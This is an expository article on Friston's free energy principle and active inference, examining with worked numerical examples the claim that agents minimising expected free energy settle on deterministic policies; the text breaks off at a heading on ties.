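# The free energy principle as a theory of agent behaviour, and the claim that it collapses to deterministic policies

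## What the free energy principle says an agent does

The free energy principle is a proposal from theoretical neuroscience about what living things have in common. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed it since the mid-2000s. It holds that any system that persists behaves as if it were keeping itself in the states typical of it. Applied to behaviour, it describes agents that act to stay close to a distribution of states they prefer or expect. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) object that agents built this way settle on one fixed action in each situation, and so show little of the variability that animals show. The strength of this objection depends on which part of the theory is meant and on what counts as variability.

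### Surprise and the bound on it

The surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. For example, a lizard that warms itself on a rock can be cold, hot or at the right temperature. If a healthy lizard spends 90 per cent of its time at the right temperature and 5 per cent in each of the other two states, then, using natural logarithms, the right temperature has a surprise of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and being hot has a surprise of −ln 0.05, about 3.0. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in their mathematical review *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the word "surprisal" because this quantity is unrelated to feeling startled.

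Entropy is average surprise, H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s), and it measures how spread out a distribution is. For the healthy lizard it is 0.39. A lizard that never left one band would have an entropy of zero, and a sick one that spent equal time in all three would have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10.

We can compare the sick lizard with the healthy one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is defined as KL(p‖C) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/C(s)] and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Here p is the distribution of the sick lizard's time across states, C is the healthy pattern, and the divergence is 0.93. The order of the distributions affects the result, and swapping them gives a divergence of 0.70.

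So far the example has treated the lizard's temperature as directly observable, but a real animal must infer the state of its body and surroundings from its senses. Suppose that the lizard's heat receptors fire strongly with probability 0.9 when its body is hot, with probability 0.1 when the temperature is right, and never when it is cold. Strong firing then has a total probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.135, and a surprise of 2.00. This sum is easy with three temperature bands, but nobody can compute it over the vast number of possible causes of a real sensory signal, so an animal that needed to know the surprise in order to act could not act.

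Variational free energy gets round the difficulty. Let o be the observation, s its hidden cause, p(o,s) the animal's model of how the two go together, and q(s) its current belief about the cause. ("Belief" here means a probability distribution and implies no conscious opinion.) Free energy is

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o,s)].

The animal has both ingredients, its belief and its model, so it can evaluate F without the impossible sum. Now p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), and putting this into the formula gives

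F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise of the observation. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, F ≥ −ln p(o). The two are equal only when the belief q matches p(s|o), the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule.

If the lizard's receptors fire and it is certain that it is hot, F is −ln 0.045, or 3.10. Bayes' rule gives only a one-third probability that it is hot, and two thirds that its temperature is right, because a healthy lizard is seldom hot. As the lizard's belief moves to those values, F falls to 2.00. This equals the surprise, so no further change in belief can lower F.

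### How action lowers surprise

The lizard can still walk into the shade. If its receptors then fall quiet, that observation has a probability of 0.865 under its model, and so a surprise of 0.15. This change in sensory input lowers the surprise itself, whereas perception could only tighten the bound on it.

*“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior* retells Friston and Klaas Stephan's comparison of a bird and a snowflake. Each stays what it is only within a certain range of temperatures. The snowflake melts when it meets warm air, whereas the bird acts on its surroundings to stay within its range. On this account, such action distinguishes living systems from non-living ones.

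Buckley and colleagues built about the simplest agent that does this. It sits on a line near a heat source, and the temperature falls with distance from the source. It gets noisy readings of the local temperature and how fast that is changing, and it can set its own speed. It starts where the temperature is 20, and the modellers want it to go where the temperature is 4. They build an error into its model of the world instead of giving it a reward for getting there. In the model, temperature drifts towards 4 of its own accord.

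For the first 25 units of time the agent cannot move. If it is equally confident in its senses and its model, its estimate of the temperature settles between the 20 it senses and the 4 it expects, and free energy drops and then levels off. (If it is far more confident in its senses, it estimates the temperature correctly.) Once it can move, it travels down the temperature gradient until it senses 4, and free energy falls again. The mistaken expectation acts like a desire, because the agent makes it come true. The rule for action involves no random choice. The agent follows the slope of free energy, and any irregularity in its path comes from the noise in its senses.

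### The principle and active inference

Researchers often use "free energy principle" and "active inference" interchangeably, but the dispute over variability is hard to follow without distinguishing the two.

The free energy principle is a general statement about systems that last. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) give two conditions for it. The system must return to a characteristic spread of states after a disturbance, and a boundary, called a Markov blanket, must separate it statistically from its environment, as skin does for a person. They argue that the inside of any such system can be described as if it held beliefs about the outside and minimised variational free energy. An animal need not know the mathematics to fit this description, and the principle does not specify what happens in its brain.

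Active inference is the family of models and algorithms that fill this gap. A typical model specifies, step by step, how an agent takes in an observation, infers what caused it, plans ahead and picks an action. Researchers have used such models to simulate reading, eye movements, addiction and play in the video game Doom, among other things. Da Costa and colleagues call both levels active inference, one "as a principle" and the other as a "process theory", but they stress the difference. The principle is meant to follow from assumptions about living systems, while the process theory is a hypothesis about the brain that can be used to derive predictions about neurons.

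The two levels also differ in how they treat the future. Variational free energy concerns observations the agent already has. To plan, an active inference agent must score courses of action whose results it has not yet seen, and the usual score is the expected free energy, G. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present their proof as a result about the free energy principle, but the proof is about G, and extending it to the principle requires a further argument.

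### Where the preferred distribution comes from

Authors give two accounts of where the preferred distribution, C(s), comes from, and they sometimes switch between them without saying so.

On one account, the modeller specifies the agent's preferences as an input to the model. The temperature of 4 in the simulation above is a preference of this kind. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) give their active inference agent a target distribution that is uniform over every location and energy level except zero energy, which gets a low probability. They chose it to put as little structure as possible into the agent's preferences. Da Costa and colleagues describe such preferences as an optimism bias: the agent's model rates the preferred sensations as more likely than it otherwise would, which makes plans that lead to them look more plausible.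 The agent may fail to attain the target distribution, and a different modeller could have chosen a different one.

On the other account, C(s) is the distribution of states that the system occupies over the long run, so nobody has to specify it. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, imagine innumerable copies of an agent, each a point in the space of possible states. The density of these points defines the agent. It must stay constant over time, because a change would mean that the agent had become something else. In the case of body temperature, this usually means that the agent has died. The density at any point is also the share of time that a single individual spends there, so the entropy of the distribution equals the individual's average surprise over a long life. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a paper on how organisms shape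 their surroundings, makes the same argument with a rabbit that repeatedly eats, shelters, sleeps and mates. It then turns the description into a norm, on which a creature need only occupy its characteristic states to be adaptive. For a human, these include a core temperature near 37 °C, and a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be both very surprising and life-threatening.

A little algebra shows how the two accounts differ. Write p̄(s) for the share of time an agent actually spends in each state. Its average surprise, measured against C, is

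−Σ p̄(s) ln C(s) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖C).

For the sick lizard this is 1.10 + 0.93, or 2.03. If C is by definition the distribution that the agent occupies, the second term is zero and average surprise equals entropy. If a modeller chose C, the second term need not be small.

This matters for the charge that the theory makes agents dull. Suppose an animal roams widely. On the long-run account, C already includes its roaming, so it would be odd to complain that the animal's preferences confine it, since they are only a record of where it goes. The drawback is that C predicts little until somebody has watched the animal for a long time. The account also assumes that organisms have a steady distribution of states, which is a substantial claim about their physics. If a modeller instead fixes C in advance, there is a definite question about what the agent will do, and the critics' proof gives an answer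 to it.

### States, actions and policies

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues state their argument in terms of a Markov decision process, a model of choice in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a from those available there, and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). That probability depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history can affect it only through the current state.

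Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, for example, test their agents on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the agent regains energy only by visiting a corner that holds food at that moment. At zero energy it can never move again. A state that the agent cannot leave is called an absorbing state, and death is the standard case. The agent also cannot see from a distance whether a corner has food. When part of the state is hidden like this, the process is partially observable, and the agent has to choose based on its belief about the hidden part.

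A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Active inference papers, including work by Da Costa and colleagues, commonly use "policy" differently, to mean a fixed sequence of actions. For a lizard, "if cold, go to the rock; if hot, go to the shade" is a policy in the first sense, while "rock, rock, shade" is an action sequence. If a cloud covers the sun, a lizard following the policy stays on the rock while it is cold, but one following the sequence goes to the shade at the third step regardless.

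In each state, a deterministic policy gives probability one to a single action. The agent's behaviour can still be unpredictable. The weather, for example, may push a lizard with a deterministic policy along a different path every day. The agent can also act differently in the same place, because the state includes more than location. On the grid, being on a square with three units of energy left is a different state from being on the same square with twenty. A deterministic policy can send the agent to the nearest food in the first state and across the grid in the second. An observer who recorded only locations would see the agent's choices vary.

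### Three measures of variability

People who say that behaviour is variable may mean at least three things.

- Action entropy is the entropy of the policy in a given state, H(A|s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), usually averaged over the states the agent visits. It is zero in every state exactly when the policy is deterministic.
- The entropy of visited states is H(p̄), the spread of the agent's time over the states it could be in.
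- Path entropy is the entropy of whole histories of actions and states. From a known starting point it is the sum, over all steps, of the action entropy and the entropy of the next state given the action.

The entropy of the states an agent visits can differ from the entropy of its actions. For example, a night guard might walk through ten rooms in a fixed, repeating order, spending equal time in each. The entropy of visited states is then ln 10, about 2.3, which is the highest possible for ten rooms. But the guard always does the same thing next in any given room, so action entropy is zero. Other patrol patterns give other combinations of the two entropies.

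| Guard | Action entropy | Entropy of visited rooms | Path entropy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks the ten rooms in a fixed order | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Picks the next room at random from all ten | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Always presses the only button of a lift that opens at random on one of the ten rooms | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Stays in one room and presses, at random, one of ten buttons that do nothing | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

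A proof that an agent has a deterministic policy therefore concerns the first column of numbers. It doesn't determine the second column or, in a noisy world, the third. To show that the agent also keeps to a small part of its world, one has to examine where it goes, and the critics use simulations to do this.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues favour an alternative, the maximum occupancy principle, which makes path entropy the goal of behaviour. An agent maximises the expected sum of αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,a) over all future steps, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The weights α and β set how much the entropies of actions and next states count. β is zero in several of their main simulations and in all of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's. The agents in these simulations maximise only future action entropy, and the guard in the lift scores zero on that measure.

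### From the brain's free energy to the collapse claim

The free energy principle began as a theory of perception. Friston's *A theory of cortical responses* (2005) proposed that the brain infers the causes of its sensory input, and learns how those causes produce it, by minimising a single quantity, its free energy. The paper drew on Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century account of perception as a kind of inference, and on methods from statistics and machine learning. A year later, *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) added action. A system can lower its free energy by changing the distribution it encodes, which is perception, or by changing how it samples the environment, which is action.

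By 2010 Friston was proposing the principle as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain, one that might cover learning, attention and optimal control theory. In 2011 Friston and Ao argued that it could explain adaptive behaviour without any notion of reward, because an agent with the right expectations about how its states will change goes where it expects to go.

Another early worry was that organisms that keep the entropy of their sensory states low would have no reason to forage or explore. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, a synthesis from 2013, answers that prior beliefs drive active inference and can include exploration, so an animal that expects to explore would be surprised if it did not. This resolves the paradox, but it does so by putting the behaviour to be explained into the prior.

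A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona made the collapse claim in its work on maximum occupancy, first posted as the preprint *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) and published in *Nature Communications* in July 2024. The researchers compare their principle with two rivals, empowerment and the free energy principle. Under empowerment, agents seek states from which their actions have the most influence on what happens next. The free energy principle, which they call "almost opposite" to theirs, makes a set of desired states highly likely. Both rivals, they write, "tend to collapse to deterministic policies with little behavioral variability". They report a proof that the best policy is deterministic for agents that minimise expected free energy. Such an agent varies its actions only when several of them tie for the best score, and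 according to the paper the ties disappear unless the target distribution is perfectly uniform.

Some researchers who work with these quantities see no opposition. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that minimising one variant, the generalised free energy, explicitly maximises the entropy of the distribution over action sequences. In a paper accepted by the International Workshop on Active Inference in 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote treat determinism as one end of a scale. Their active inference agent chooses actions at random, with better-scoring actions more probable, and a precision parameter sets how strongly it favours the best one. As that parameter goes to infinity, the policy becomes deterministic except when actions tie for best.

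## Expected free energy and how an agent chooses with it

A lizard deciding whether to climb onto a rock can't yet calculate the variational free energy of being there, because the formula requires an observation and the lizard can only predict what it would sense. Active inference therefore scores a course of action by averaging over predicted observations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that this averaging is why the score is called "expected" free energy.

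### Scoring actions when the state is known

The simplest case is an agent that always knows its state and how its actions change it. For this case Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define G as the KL divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. For a single action,

G(a|s) = KL(p(s′|s,a)‖C(s′)).

Suppose the lizard is cold, and C is still 0.9 for the right temperature and 0.05 each for hot and cold. The lizard can climb onto a sunny rock, enter a warm burrow or stay where it is.

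| Option | Chance of right / hot / cold | Expected surprise | Entropy of next state | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Burrow | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Stay | 0.1 / 0 / 0.9 | 2.71 | 0.33 | 2.38 |

The rock gets the best score, although the burrow is certain to bring the lizard to the right temperature. The reason is that the divergence splits into two parts:

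G(a|s) = −Σ p(s′|s,a) ln C(s′) − H(S′|s,a).

The first part is the surprise the lizard expects, measured against its preferences. The second subtracts the entropy of the next state, which favours actions with varied outcomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues connect this with keeping one's options open. The lizard's target is to be at the right temperature 90 per cent of the time, and in KL divergence the rock's 80 per cent is closer to that target than the burrow's 100. With a stronger preference, of 0.99 for the right temperature and 0.005 for each of the others, the burrow would have the lower score, 0.01 against the rock's 0.43. In both cases the entropy in the formula is that of the next state, not of the action. Under the first preference, a lizard that always takes the lowest-scoring option climbs the rock every time, so its action entropy is zero.

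G for an action sequence compares whole predicted paths of states with preferred paths. The number of possible paths grows very quickly with their length, so modellers usually treat the steps as separate and add up one divergence per step. They can also build C from rewards by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is the reward in state s and β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the action sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the one with the greatest entropy of future states has the lowest G.

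### Risk, ambiguity and information

When the state is hidden, the agent has only a predicted distribution over states, q(s|a), from which it works out a predicted distribution over observations, q(o|a). If its preferences are about observations, then

G(a) = KL(q(o|a)‖C(o)) + Σ q(s|a) H(O|s).

An agent lowers the first term, called risk, by acting so that its predicted observations match its preferred ones. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of observations given the state. It is high where the senses are unreliable and a single state can produce many different observations, so an agent that minimises it goes where it can sense its surroundings clearly.

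Expanding the risk as before, into expected surprise minus entropy, gives another form:

G(a) = −Σ q(o|a) ln C(o) − I(S;O|a).

Here I is the mutual information between states and observations, which equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. It measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. In this form, an agent pursues both observations it prefers and observations that will change its beliefs about the hidden state. If it is also unsure of the rules of its world, it can add a term for what it would learn about them, which active inference papers call novelty.

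*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a three-armed gambling machine. One side arm tends to win and the other tends to lose, but the player does not know which is which. Pulling the central arm neither wins nor loses, but it reveals the better side arm. A player who has pulled a side arm cannot switch to the other. Suppose the better arm wins 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent. Let C be 0.64 for a win, 0.04 for a loss and 0.16 for each of the two possible signals from the central arm.

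| First pull | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side arm | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.19 | 1.64 |
| Central arm | 1.14 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

A player who cared only about expected surprise would be indifferent between the arms. The central arm has a lower G by 0.50 in both forms, because it is less ambiguous by that amount in one and more informative by that amount in the other. Once the player knows which side arm is better, the central arm provides no new information and loses this advantage.

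Some papers, including the one by Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, put preferences on hidden states instead, and measure risk as KL(q(s|a)‖C(s)). Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that risk over states plus ambiguity is in general only an upper bound on risk over observations plus ambiguity. The two are equal when each observation identifies the state. Preferences over observations can also conflict with the agent's own model. In one of the paper's examples, there are two states, and an observation has a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. To want that observation 80 per cent of the time, an agent would have to want the first and second states with impossible probabilities of 2 and −1 respectively. Preferences over states avoid this problem, but they are hard to specify when a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows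 what they represent.

### Plans that adapt to what happens

Most early active inference models scored fixed action sequences. In the gambling game, one such sequence is "central arm, then left". It commits the player to the left arm whatever the central arm reveals, so its total score is 1.14 + 1.64 = 2.78. Pulling the same side arm twice gives a worse score, 3.28, so the player still starts with the central arm, but only because the information counts in its own right. The calculation leaves out how the player could use that information to choose the second pull.

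Sophisticated inference brings it in. The agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would then do. When the state is known, the score becomes a recursion:

G(a|s) = KL(p(s′|s,a)‖C(s′)) + Σ p(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) G(a′|s′).

The agent starts at the last step of its plan, where only the first term is present, and works backwards. At each earlier step, it adds the score of the immediate outcome to the average score of what it would do next. When states are hidden, the agent plans over its future beliefs. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) defines G at each step as the expected surprise minus the information gain, plus the average G of later actions.

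A sophisticated player knows that after the central arm it will pull the better side arm, which has a score of 1.00. The total for starting in the centre therefore falls to 2.14, compared with 3.35 for starting with a side arm and having to stay there. The central arm's lead grows from 0.50 to 1.21, which is why Friston and colleagues describe the sophisticated player as more confident in its choice.

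The two methods can also choose different actions. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that the standard scheme, in the limit of sharp preferences, is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. The scheme scores each action by adding up exp(−G) over every sequence that begins with it, including sequences the agent would never carry out. Suppose action A begins one sequence with a G of 1 and two with a G of 5, while each of the three sequences beginning with B has a G of 1.5. A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.67, so the agent picks B even though the best sequence starts with A. Their version of sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

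*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compared the methods in a small maze with two possible goals. A cue shows which goal is the right one, but the agent lands in a random position when it leaves the cue, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. It can also settle for a safe spot with about a third of the full reward. Over 200 episodes, the agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in 66 per cent of episodes and reached the right goal in 61 per cent. The sophisticated agent always visited the cue and reached the right goal in 94 per cent. The fixed-sequence agent replanned after every step, but it undervalued the cue because its scoring did not account for that later replanning.

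The drawback is the amount of computation required, because the tree of possible actions and observations branches at every step. Programs save time by abandoning branches the agent is unlikely to follow. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) gives the example of a search that drops any branch whose action has a probability below 1/16, and warns that such a search can miss preferred outcomes deeper in the tree.

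### From scores to choices

Given a G for each action, the usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(−kG), where k is the precision. This rule, known as the softmax, is the exact solution to a particular problem. Suppose that the agent wants a low G but also gets a bonus for varied action. It then minimises

J(π) = Σ π(a) G(a) − H(π)/k.

Let Z be the sum of exp(−kG(a)) over all actions, and let π*(a) = exp(−kG(a))/Z be the softmax policy. Taking logarithms gives kG(a) = −ln π*(a) − ln Z, and substituting this into J gives

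J(π) = (1/k) KL(π‖π*) − (1/k) ln Z.

The agent's choice of policy affects only the first term. That term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the softmax policy is the only minimiser.

For the cold lizard, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Precision k | Rock | Burrow | Stay | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
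| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.02 |

At a precision of 1, the lizard chooses the rock and the burrow about equally often, because their scores are close, but it seldom stays in the cold. At 100, it almost always chooses the rock. Its choices vary because of the bonus, H(π)/k, and an agent that minimised expected G alone would have no reason to vary them. Whether the softmax answers the charge of determinism therefore depends partly on whether the bonus belongs to the theory.

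Active inference treats the agent's own course of action as an unknown to infer, like the cause of a sensation, and one argument derives the softmax rule from this. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that the full objective is then a KL divergence between the agent's distribution over action sequences and exp(−G), where G is the expected free energy summed over time. Minimising this divergence gives the softmax with a precision of 1. On this reading, the bonus for varied action is the entropy term that any such divergence contains.

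### Precision, habit and the last step

In the simplest models the precision k is fixed, often at 1, or the modeller tunes it. *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference* (Çatal, Nauta and colleagues, 2019) describes k as governing both how goal-directed and how random the agent is. In other models the agent infers k, raising its estimate when new observations shift its beliefs towards action sequences that already had a low G and lowering it when they shift its beliefs away from those sequences. Da Costa and colleagues, in their synthesis of discrete models, list research that links this inferred precision to dopamine release, including a brain-imaging study.

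Precision, k, is easy to confuse with β, the sharpness of preferences. Raising β changes C, which can change which action has the lowest G, as when a stronger preference for the right temperature sent the lizard to the burrow. Raising k doesn't change how the actions rank, but makes the agent more likely to choose the one with the lowest G. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues use "zero temperature limit" to mean an unlimited β, although much of the literature on choice uses it to mean an unlimited k.

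Habits enter as a prior over action sequences. In Friston and colleagues' formula, the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(−E − F − G). E is low for habitual sequences, and F, the variational free energy, is low for sequences that fit what the agent has observed so far. F matters for agents that have to infer what they have just done. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares these agents with ones that keep a record of their own actions. If precision multiplies G alone, it determines how heavily G counts against habit. Suppose the lizard has a habit of entering the burrow 80 per cent of the time and doing each of the other things 10 per cent of the time. At a precision of 1 it enters the burrow with probability 0.87, but at a precision of 100 it climbs the rock with probability 0.98. Çatal and colleagues use "habit" differently, to mean a neural network that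 is trained to minimise G and maps states directly to actions without planning.

The agent still has to turn its probabilities into a single action. It can draw an action at random according to them, as the agent of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote does, or it can take the most probable one. Many published agents do the latter, including the standard scheme in Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues and the agents of Nuijten and colleagues. Çatal and colleagues' planner tries out random action sequences in its model of the world and carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest G. The sophisticated scheme in Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues draws at random only among actions that tie for the best score. Except for the agent of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, all of these agents are deterministic apart from ties and any randomness in the search, even those that compute a softmax along the way. *Active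 inference for action-unaware agents* formally defines an agent with the decision rule as a separate component, alongside the preferences and the model of the world. Two agents with the same preferences, model and G can therefore differ greatly in how varied their actions are.

### Where expected free energy comes from

The usual argument for G begins with the free energy principle. If everything about an organism changes so as to minimise free energy, its choices must minimise it too, and the only consistent belief it can have about its future is that it will act to keep free energy low. Since the future is uncertain, it must minimise the free energy it expects. Millidge and colleagues object that more than one quantity could count as the free energy of the future, so this argument does not single out G. The quantity they find most natural does not lead to exploration.

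To build it, they keep the terms of variational free energy and average over predicted observations. Leaving the action out of the notation, and writing p̃(o,s) for a model of the world that includes the agent's preferences, the two candidates are

free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)],

expected free energy = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o,s)].

The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief about the state after the observation, q(s|o), as variational free energy does, while G contains its belief before the observation, q(s). On average the two differ by the information gain, so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, as variational free energy is on surprise. When the agent's inferences are accurate, G is a lower bound on expected surprise, and an agent can reduce G by learning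 more without reducing expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is in G "by construction".

They add that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would try to explore as little as possible, because one way of splitting that quantity includes information gain as a term to be minimised. That claim is too strong for an agent whose inferences are exact. In the gambling game, better accuracy balances the information gain term, and every first pull scores 1.83. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the central arm, but it also has no reason to choose it, and the objection requires only the latter.

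They propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it desires, taken over states and observations together. It contains the same information gain as G and reduces to variational free energy once the observation is known, so one quantity could serve for both perception and planning. It also favours unpredictable observations, which offsets the ambiguity in G. In the gambling game this leaves only the risk, which is 1.14 for every arm, so the preference for the central arm disappears again. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) makes the related point that repairing the formula for G so that it becomes a true KL divergence removes its ambiguity term.

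Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) also argues for G from physics, deriving it as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future state. According to Champion and colleagues, later work in this line shows that the different forms of G agree for systems with almost no random fluctuations. Such systems have almost no ambiguity, so the term that drives much of the exploration is redundant in the case where the derivation is cleanest.

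Nuijten and colleagues take another route, which they first posted in April 2025. They keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the agent's model. Suppose that an agent computes variational free energy over a whole imagined future, with a preference for certain states built into its model. If its predictions agree with the model, most terms cancel, and apart from a term for the choice of actions what remains is expected surprise. The authors then multiply the model by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

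- The first favours action sequences with a high entropy of future states, and turns expected surprise into risk.
- The second favours states that give clear observations, and adds ambiguity.
- The third favours observations from which the agent would learn about the rules of its world, and adds novelty.

With these in place, they prove that variational free energy equals expected G plus a complexity term and a constant. The complexity term measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future, including its own actions, depart from its original model. Minimising the total gives each action sequence a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−G − c), where c is the part of the complexity due to that sequence's predicted states and observations. When predictions agree with the model, c is zero and this is the softmax with a precision of 1. The free energy again includes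 the bonus for varied action, but *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the method, adds a correction that cancels the bonus.

This answers part of the objection. An agent can plan with G by minimising variational free energy, with no second objective. But the priors are unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, so it has to adjust both until they agree. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce G. The free energy principle does not require an agent to have these priors, so exploration is still built in, now through the model instead of the objective.

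Their experiments show how much depends on the priors. In a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue showing which arm, the agent with the priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two versions of the agent without the priors never visited the cue and chose the rewarded arm about half the time. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the agent with the priors succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, and so did one of the versions without them. Nothing in that task had to be learned from a separate cue, and the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around.

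Kouw keeps the model unchanged but constrains planning so that the agent must expect to gain at least as much information as the entropy of its preferred observations. The strength of its drive to explore then depends on how hard this constraint is to meet. When the strength is 1, the agent chooses with exactly the probabilities given by the softmax on G. If the agent would gain enough information without this drive, the strength is 0 and the agent pursues only its preferences.

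## The proof that the best policy is deterministic

An agent that always takes the action with the lowest G has a deterministic policy because of how it chooses. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove the stronger result that even if the agent can use any policy, including one that mixes actions at random, it cannot do better than the best deterministic policy.

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) limits this result to "specific, recent implementations" of the free energy principle. The introduction to the same Barcelona group's 2024 paper applies it to the principle without that limit. Only the narrower claim is accurate, because the proof needs premises that only some versions of active inference satisfy.

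### The premises

The agent has a finite number of steps ahead of it, and its policy may depend on how many remain. The proof assumes that:

- the agent observes its state and knows the dynamics of the world, p(s′|s,a);
- its goal is the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states, averaged over the actions it might take;
- its preference for a path is the product of its preferences for the separate states on it, with the same C at every step;
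- it finds the policy that makes this goal exactly as small as possible.

Write g(s,a) for the score of a single step, KL(p(s′|s,a)‖C(s′)), as in the cold lizard's choice between the rock and the burrow. Under these premises, the goal is the expected value of

g(s₀,a₀) + g(s₁,a₁) + … ,

with one term for each step. The world and the preferences fix every g in advance. The policy affects only how often the agent incurs each of them.

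### Working backwards from the last step

With one step left, an agent in state s has the goal

Σ π(a|s) g(s,a).

This is an average of the actions' scores, weighted by the policy π, so the goal is linear in π. The average can't be lower than the lowest score, and it equals that score only when all the weight is on actions that have it. So the agent does best by always taking the action with the lowest score, and it can mix actions without loss only if they tie for the lowest.

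Suppose that an agent faces two doors. The first always leads to a state with C = 0.6 and the second to a state with C = 0.4. Because the outcomes are certain, each door's score is just the surprise of the state behind it, which is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for the first and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 for the second. If the agent takes the first door with probability x, its average score is 0.916 − 0.405x. Choosing by a fair coin gives 0.714, and taking the first door 60 per cent of the time, in line with the preferences, gives 0.673. The score is lowest at x = 1, where it is 0.511, so the best policy never visits the second state, even though the agent prefers the first by only a modest margin.

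Now take the step before last. Let G*(s′) be the best score the agent can get on the final step if it is then in state s′. Its goal with two steps left is

Σ π(a|s) [g(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) G*(s′)].

The quantity in square brackets is again a fixed number for each action, so the goal is again an average and the same argument applies. The agent can use the best later scores because a lower later score never makes the total worse, and because its choice now doesn't limit its later choices in any given state. Repeating the argument one step at a time, a method called backward induction, extends the result back to the start of the plan.

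For example, suppose the agent starts in a hall with doors to a kitchen and a study. The kitchen leads only to a cellar, and the study leads only to the kitchen. The agent has to move at every step, and C is 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the study and 0.2 for the cellar.

| First move | Score of first step | Score of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Study | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

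With two steps left, the agent goes to the study, and any mixture of the two doors scores between 1.90 and 2.30. With one step left, it would go to the kitchen. Its policy is deterministic in both cases, but an observer who didn't know how much time the agent had would see it leave the same hall by different doors. If the agent always planned the same number of steps ahead, or planned over an endless future with later steps discounted, its choice wouldn't depend on the time left.

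How far ahead an agent plans can greatly affect which fixed course it takes. In their paper on sophisticated inference, Friston and colleagues simulated a rat that knew its way around an eight-by-eight maze and wanted to reach the centre. Some squares gave it a mild shock. When the rat planned one or three steps ahead, it stopped at a barrier of these squares near the centre and stayed there, because every short excursion scored worse than staying put. When it planned four steps ahead, it took the shortest path there, even though parts of that path led away from the centre.

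### Ties

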